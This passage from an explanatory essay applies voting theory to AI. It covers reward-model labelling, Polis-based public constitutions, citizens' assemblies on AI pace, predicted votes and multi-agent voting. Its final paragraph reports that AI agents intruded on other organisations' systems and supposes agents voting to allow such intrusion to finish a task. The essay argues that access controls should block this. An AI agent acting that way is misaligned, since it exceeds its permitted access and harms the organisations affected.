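| What happened to ties and disagreements? | Majority labels favour A; dropping every pair with less than 60% agreement leaves only B against C, and no information about A |
| Which loss did training use, and what kind of reward model? | The standard loss with unrestricted scores favours B; Nash learning favours A |

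A large number of labels doesn't settle the first two questions. Qiu calculates how many labels are needed for the collective choice to reflect the population. The number grows with the complexity of the model and roughly quadruples each time the permitted error halves. But the calculation assumes that the people and the questions are random samples of those that matter, and if the sample of people is biased, collecting more labels from them doesn't remove the bias.

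The auditor should also ask for the data and refit the reward model with majority labels, with near-copies grouped together, and with each group of annotators left out in turn. If the same answers still rank highest, the choice of rule matters little for those prompts. Where the top answers change, the developer should have to explain its choice of rule. These checks are possible only if developers keep an anonymous annotator identifier and the annotator's group with every label.

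## Choosing a rule for decisions made about, with or by AI

The home-care agency has to decide about an AI system. Other organisations use AI to help them decide, by predicting how people would vote, and some let groups of AI agents decide together. In each case, Conitzer and colleagues would have the organiser settle what the options are, who gives input, what form the input takes and how to combine it.

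Options are harder to define for decisions about AI than in an election. People could in theory vote on a model's internal settings, but nobody would understand what they were voting on, so organisers ask about principles or sample answers instead. If they can't consult everyone affected, they can draw a representative sample, let people elect representatives, or let each person delegate their vote to someone who may delegate it again. The input should be natural for people to give, informative about their values and usable in training. Free-text comments are natural and informative but hard to train on.

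### Public rules for an AI system's behaviour

Polis is an online platform where people write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's. Its software places people who vote alike close together on a two-dimensional map, then divides the map into opinion groups. A statement's group-aware consensus is the product of the shares of each group that agree with it. With two groups, a statement scores 0.81 if 90% of each group agrees with it, but only 0.5 if everyone in one group and half of the other agree.

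In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used Polis to write principles for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment, which built on Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model judges answers against a written list of principles. The organisers recruited 1,002 American adults with some familiarity with generative AI. Participants submitted 1,127 statements, and the organisers kept 275 after removing duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything that training couldn't achieve. Participants cast 38,252 votes, and the software found two opinion groups.

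The organisers set the consensus threshold by matching the number of ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution, not by applying a theory. The constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so they took the highest-scoring statements until they also had 95, which put the threshold at 0.723. They then merged similar statements by hand and reworded each as an instruction, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

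*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this is a kind of majority rule, but the scoring required more than a simple majority. Even if everyone in one group agreed with a statement, more than 72% of the other group had to agree too. A minority large enough to form its own group therefore had something close to a veto, though a minority scattered across both groups did not. The result also depends on the number of groups. A statement with 90% support in each of two groups passes, but if the software had divided the same people into four groups with 90% support in each, the score would drop to 0.66 and the statement would fail.

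The home-care approvals show where the method stops being useful. Suppose the two groups are the 51 people who rank A first and the 49 who rank it last. C then scores 0.29, because 15 of the 51 and all of the 49 approve it, while A and B score zero. Polis is good at finding what opposing groups already agree on, so it is better for compiling a list of principles than for settling a single dispute.

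Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. About half the concepts in the two documents overlapped, but the public's put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias in all nine categories of a test for social stereotypes, and did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics. Its answers to political survey questions were 2–3 percentage points less representative of Americans across the whole political spectrum, probably because it declined more often to give an opinion. Raters found no significant difference in helpfulness and a barely significant one in harmlessness, but Huang and colleagues label the harmlessness scores inconsistently, so it isn't clear which model was rated less harmful.

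The experiment did not directly measure whether a model followed its principles, and it left the model to resolve conflicts between them. Under one of the organisers' example statements, the AI should protect free speech, even for potentially offensive content. Under another, it should not say racist or sexist things. People who vote on statements one at a time can approve both without deciding which should take priority.

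In OpenAI's collective alignment exercise of August 2025, more than 1,000 people from several countries ranked possible responses to value-laden prompts. OpenAI compared their rankings with those implied by its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. The rankings mostly agreed. Where they differed, OpenAI made some changes to the document and declined to make others. Ranking concrete answers makes conflicts between principles harder to overlook, but the public's rankings were advisory because OpenAI chose which disagreements to act on.

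Companies don't routinely consult even this much. The political theorist Hélène Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, points out that a small team at Anthropic wrote the constitution the company published in January 2026, with input from the model and a few outside experts but not from the public. She advised OpenAI's 2023 programme on democratic input, which funded ten teams, and says the programme never came close to what OpenAI's reach could support.

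### A council that picks three constitutions

*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes that a council of 100 randomly selected Americans choose three constitutions for AI models. A developer that wanted certain federal contracts would have to train its models on one of them. Council members would serve two years, after a three-month briefing. Labs, research organisations and anyone with 100,000 signatures could submit constitutions. A federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would check the submissions for missing components and undue risks but wouldn't choose between them.

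Frazier offers this as a sketch. Its effect would depend heavily on the council's voting rule. If the three constitutions with the most approvals won, 52 members who voted alike could fill all three places, perhaps with near-copies from the same lab. A proportional rule like those in the section on approvals would let any 34 members with a common favourite secure a place for it.

A proportional rule is attractive when each group benefits from its own winner, but here a developer has to adopt only one of the three. If 34 members secured a place for a constitution with weak safeguards, every developer could adopt it and the other two would have no effect. The council should therefore vote in two stages. Members would first mark every constitution they could accept as the only one in use, and those with fewer than 67 marks would drop out. A proportional rule would then choose among the rest.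 The drawback is that 34 members could block a strict constitution as easily as a lax one.

The federal body would have considerable power even without a vote, because it would screen the list and probably help write the briefing. As earlier sections showed, either task can strongly affect the result. The body should publish its reasons for every rejection, and the council should be able to ask an outside expert for a second opinion.

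### A citizens' assembly on the pace of AI

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) covers five American polls in 2026 in which between 55% and 77% of adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The wording differed between polls, and a majority for "slower" doesn't show how much slower people want AI to move.

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's founding minister of digital affairs, argue for a citizens' assembly that represents the world's diversity and is independent of both labs and governments. They compare the AI race to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post, but each can leave to catch a hare alone. All of them prefer the stag, and they settle for a hare only when they stop trusting the others.

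A small drop in reliability can end cooperation. Suppose each of six hunters values a share of the stag at 3 and a hare at 1. A hunter should stay if the chance that all five others stay is above one third. If each is 90% reliable, that chance is 59%. If each is 80% reliable, it is just under 33%, and everyone hunts hares instead. Labs and governments likewise need some assurance that their rivals are keeping to the agreed pace. Landemore and Tang think evaluators can provide part of it by inspecting the labs, but a rival government has little reason to trust evaluators who are brought in by the labs and apply the labs' own risk thresholds. Labs and governments therefore also need a witness that all sides find credible.

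The argument depends on whether the race is a stag hunt. If racing while everyone else waits is worth 4, more than waiting together, then assurance makes things worse, because a lab that knows its rivals will wait has the most to gain by racing. Landemore and Tang answer that a temporary lead might ruin everyone, including the leader. That may be true, but it will deter the players only if they believe it, and Hendrix quotes President Trump telling reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins".

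An assembly also suits some tasks better than others. *What an AI Citizens Assembly Should and Should Not Decide*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends using one to say how much risk a society should accept and to review afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. An assembly is less suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which takes speed and specialist knowledge and may involve dangerous information. Officials have to act in an emergency, but an assembly could set limits beforehand on what they may do. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, similarly wants the public to define values and priorities and experts to work out the implementation. He lists bodies already working on AI, including a civic assembly in Snohomish and panels in Utah.

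Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026) describes an encouraging precedent. In 1976, Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA research in Cambridge, Massachusetts. A board of residents, including a nurse, a nun and an engineer, held months of hearings and recommended safeguards much like those scientists had proposed the year before. The biotechnology industry later flourished in the city. But Cambridge was deciding about a laboratory within its own boundaries, whereas a global assembly would have to influence the US and Chinese governments without authority over either.

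Some critics reject replacing elections with assemblies. The Nation's *Can We Save Democracy?*, a review of Landemore's book on government without politicians, accuses her of trying to save democracy by removing what makes it democratic. This charge has less force against an assembly that sits alongside an elected government. But people who aren't chosen by lot still can't vote the assembly's members out, which is a reason to give it a narrow question.

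Pace could be such a question, because most people's preferences about it can probably be placed along a single line. Each member could say how many months independent evaluators should have with a new model before its release, and the assembly could adopt the median. Members would gain nothing by exaggerating, as with the agency's appeal deadline.

### Predicted votes on individual cases

A constitution is one decision that applies to many cases. An AI system could instead hold a simulated vote on each case. In 2018, Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues built such a system (*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*) from choices people had made on the Moral Machine website, which asked visitors whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. About 1.3 million people had made some 18 million choices, or roughly 14 each.

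1. The system learned a model of each person, with weights for features such as how many people were at risk, their ages and whether they were crossing legally.
2. It averaged those weights to get one model of the whole electorate.
3. Given a new dilemma, it chose the option that the averaged model predicted would win a vote.

Noothigattu and colleagues proved that many standard rules, including Borda and Copeland, would choose the same option in the third step. The rules agree because the averaging has already removed most of the disagreement among people. The single model puts every option on one scale, so it can't represent a split like the one in the home-care case, where the winner depends on the rule. The averaging is itself an aggregation rule, and it gives more influence to people whose choices were more consistent, because their models have larger weights.

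They presented the system as a proof of concept. WeBuildAI, the food-donation project from the section on weights, applied the same idea. Conitzer and colleagues suggest a version for chatbots. For each question, the chatbot would draft many answers, predict how a representative panel would rate each one, and return the winner of a simulated vote. It could also return several winners as a list of typical answers. The Habermas Machine uses predicted rankings more cautiously, only to narrow down its drafts, and leaves the final ranking to the participants.

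The caution is sensible, because a predictor can be right about most people and still get the result wrong. Suppose A beats B 51–49 in the home-care vote. If a predictor is right about 90% of each side's supporters, A's expected share of the predicted vote is 0.9 × 51 + 0.1 × 49 = 50.8, so A still leads. If it is instead right about 90% of A's supporters and 95% of B's, A's expected share falls to 0.9 × 51 + 0.05 × 49 ≈ 48.4 and B leads, even though the predictor is right about more people.

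Language models may well make uneven errors of this kind. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 leading models with a survey of values in 88 countries. The models' answers often expressed more extreme values than the average respondent's, and tended to show less moral diversity than exists across the world. People may also lack a settled preference to predict. Conitzer and colleagues mention research on kidney allocation in which people became indecisive when their answers would have moral consequences.

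Even if the predictions improved, people could still object that nobody has taken part. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* introduces an essay series in which Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels criticise simulations that replace citizens with an algorithm's version of them. A recipient who votes can hear a new argument, change her mind or complain about the question, but a model of her built last year does none of this. Real votes aren't practical for thousands of routine cases, so the fair comparison there is between predictions and an official's discretion or a fixed formula. The agency could use predictions for those cases if it regularly put a random sample to real people, compared the errors for each group, and sent every close case to a person.

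### Groups of AI agents

Developers often have several AI agents answer the same question and then combine the answers. The agents can vote, or they can discuss the question until enough of them accept one answer. In *Voting or Consensus?* (2025), Lars Kaesberg and colleagues compared seven procedures, changing only the procedure between runs. Compared with the alternatives, voting improved performance by 13.2% on reasoning tasks, and consensus improved it by 2.8% on knowledge tasks. Adding agents helped, but more rounds of discussion before a vote made the results worse.

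Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, tested voting and debate separately on seven benchmarks and found that majority voting accounted for most of the improvement that others had credited to debate. They explain this with a mathematical model in which an agent that reads the others' answers may switch from wrong to right or from right to wrong, and on average these changes cancel out. Discussion then makes the agents more alike but not more accurate, unless something in the process favours correct answers, such as a calculation that they can check.

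These experiments used models well behind the best ones of late 2026, on questions with known answers. For such questions, they support a simple default in which agents answer separately, vote, and discuss only if they can test one another's claims. They provide little evidence about choices between competing interests, where an apparent consensus could be especially misleading because groups of language models agree more than the people they imitate (see the section on deliberation).

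Voting helps less when the agents make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues examined more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If wrong answers were spread evenly over the three wrong options in a four-option question, the figure would be 33%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

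Copies of a single model should be worse still. If the correlation between any two agents' votes is ρ, then n agents estimate the vote share only as precisely as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, nine copies are as precise as 1.8 independent voters, and adding more copies can never raise that figure above two. Sampling one model several times still removes some random error, but the size of the majority is then better evidence that the answer is repeatable than that it is right.

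Copies also cause trouble when agents represent different people, because a company that runs 50 agents could outvote 40 people who run one each. Conitzer and colleagues point to false-name-proofness, the property that nobody can gain by taking part under several names. A simple way to get close to this is to check who runs each agent and give each person or organisation one vote, however many agents they run.

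### Choosing the rule itself

*Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (Berker, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) uses the ballots to help choose the rule. Its method splits the voters at random into two halves, applies every candidate rule to each half, and selects the rule whose two results differ least on average. The work was partly motivated by conference reviewing. When the AI conference NeurIPS had two panels judge the same papers in 2014 and 2021, the panels disagreed about more than half of the accepted papers.

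The method usually compares complete rankings, but it can also compare winners. Here is what it would find in the original home-care case.

| Rule | Chance that both halves choose the same winner | That winner |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise majority | 8% | A |
| Borda points | 53% | B |
| Approvals | 81% | C |

Pairwise majority does badly on consistency because A leads B by only two votes. If one half of the voters prefers A by three or more votes, the other half must prefer B. Approval voting therefore does better on consistency, but it elects C, which loses to both A and B in pairwise votes.

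An agency shouldn't adopt C on that basis. Consistency measures how little a result depends on who happened to be on the panel, which is useful when a few hundred annotators stand in for millions of users, but a consistent result can still be unfair. A rule that always chose A would be perfectly consistent, which is why Berker and colleagues consider only rules that treat all voters and all proposals alike. Letting the ballots select the rule also gives voters a second way to manipulate the result, so running the test on a pilot vote would be safer.

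Another approach is to rank the conditions a rule should meet and decide each case by the first condition that settles it. Abramowitz and Mattei (2025), in *Axiomatic Choice*, found a problem with this approach, which they call the Decision-Evaluation Paradox. Suppose the agency's first condition is that the rule always elects the Condorcet winner, and its second is that the rule meets Young's four conditions, which only Borda does. In the original case, the first condition selects A. The cyclic version has no Condorcet winner, so the second condition applies and selects B by Borda points. But the agency's overall procedure isn't Borda, since Borda would have chosen B in the original case too. The agency would therefore be wrong to defend its second decision by saying that it had followed a rule with Young's properties. It can avoid this problem by checking the procedure as a whole.

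Both methods leave someone to choose the candidate rules, the measure of disagreement or the order of the conditions. Could the 100 people vote on the rule instead? If everyone knows that pairwise majority leads to A, Borda to B and approval to C, they will rank the rules exactly as they rank the proposals. Pairwise majority then elects pairwise majority, Borda elects Borda and, if people approve the rules as they approved the proposals, approval elects approval. The vote has settled nothing. (Rules don't always choose themselves. Semih Koray proved in 2000 that, under mild conditions, only a dictatorship does so against every possible set of rivals.)

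People can end the regress by agreeing on a rule, even though no rule can justify itself. People who don't yet know what the proposals will be can't work out which rule favours their own, so they have more reason to discuss which properties they want a rule to have. The agency should therefore adopt a rule for a whole series of decisions, and let changes to it take effect only after the next decision.

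### What to keep off the ballot

Some limits should hold regardless of the vote. As the previous section noted, the voters in AI training can be written principles. If helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness each had one vote, an answer that was helpful, honest and dangerous would win 2–1. Giving harmlessness more weight would only make it harder to override. A firm limit has to filter out unacceptable options before the votes are counted.

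But whoever writes the filter can decide the result. Suppose the agency first rules that nobody's hours may fall unless a caseworker has reviewed the case. That excludes A as it stands, and B then beats C 65–35. The 51 people who prefer A could fairly ask whether the rule protects a right or is a way to defeat them. The rule is easier to defend if it existed before the proposals, names a specific harm and also applies to the present system. A's supporters could make their proposal eligible by adding the review. A general veto over any change would be much harder to justify, because it would protect the existing system and whatever harm it already does.

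Individual rights can also conflict with unanimous preferences, as Amartya Sen proved in 1970. Suppose a mother and her adult son both receive care, and each has the right to decide whether the AI system may read their own file. She would prefer that it read neither file, but would rather it read hers than his. He wants it to read one file, preferably hers. She uses her right to refuse access to her file, and he uses his to allow access to his own. The system therefore reads his file, although both of them would prefer it to read hers. The sensible remedy is to let her waive her right. Nobody else should be able to waive it for her, whether by majority vote or by predicting what she would say.

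Safety limits on AI agents also need to be independent of the vote. Hendrix notes that agents operated by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all intruded on other organisations' systems in 2026. A group of agents could vote unanimously for such an intrusion because it would help them finish a task. They have no authority to permit it, so their access controls should block it whatever the result of the vote.
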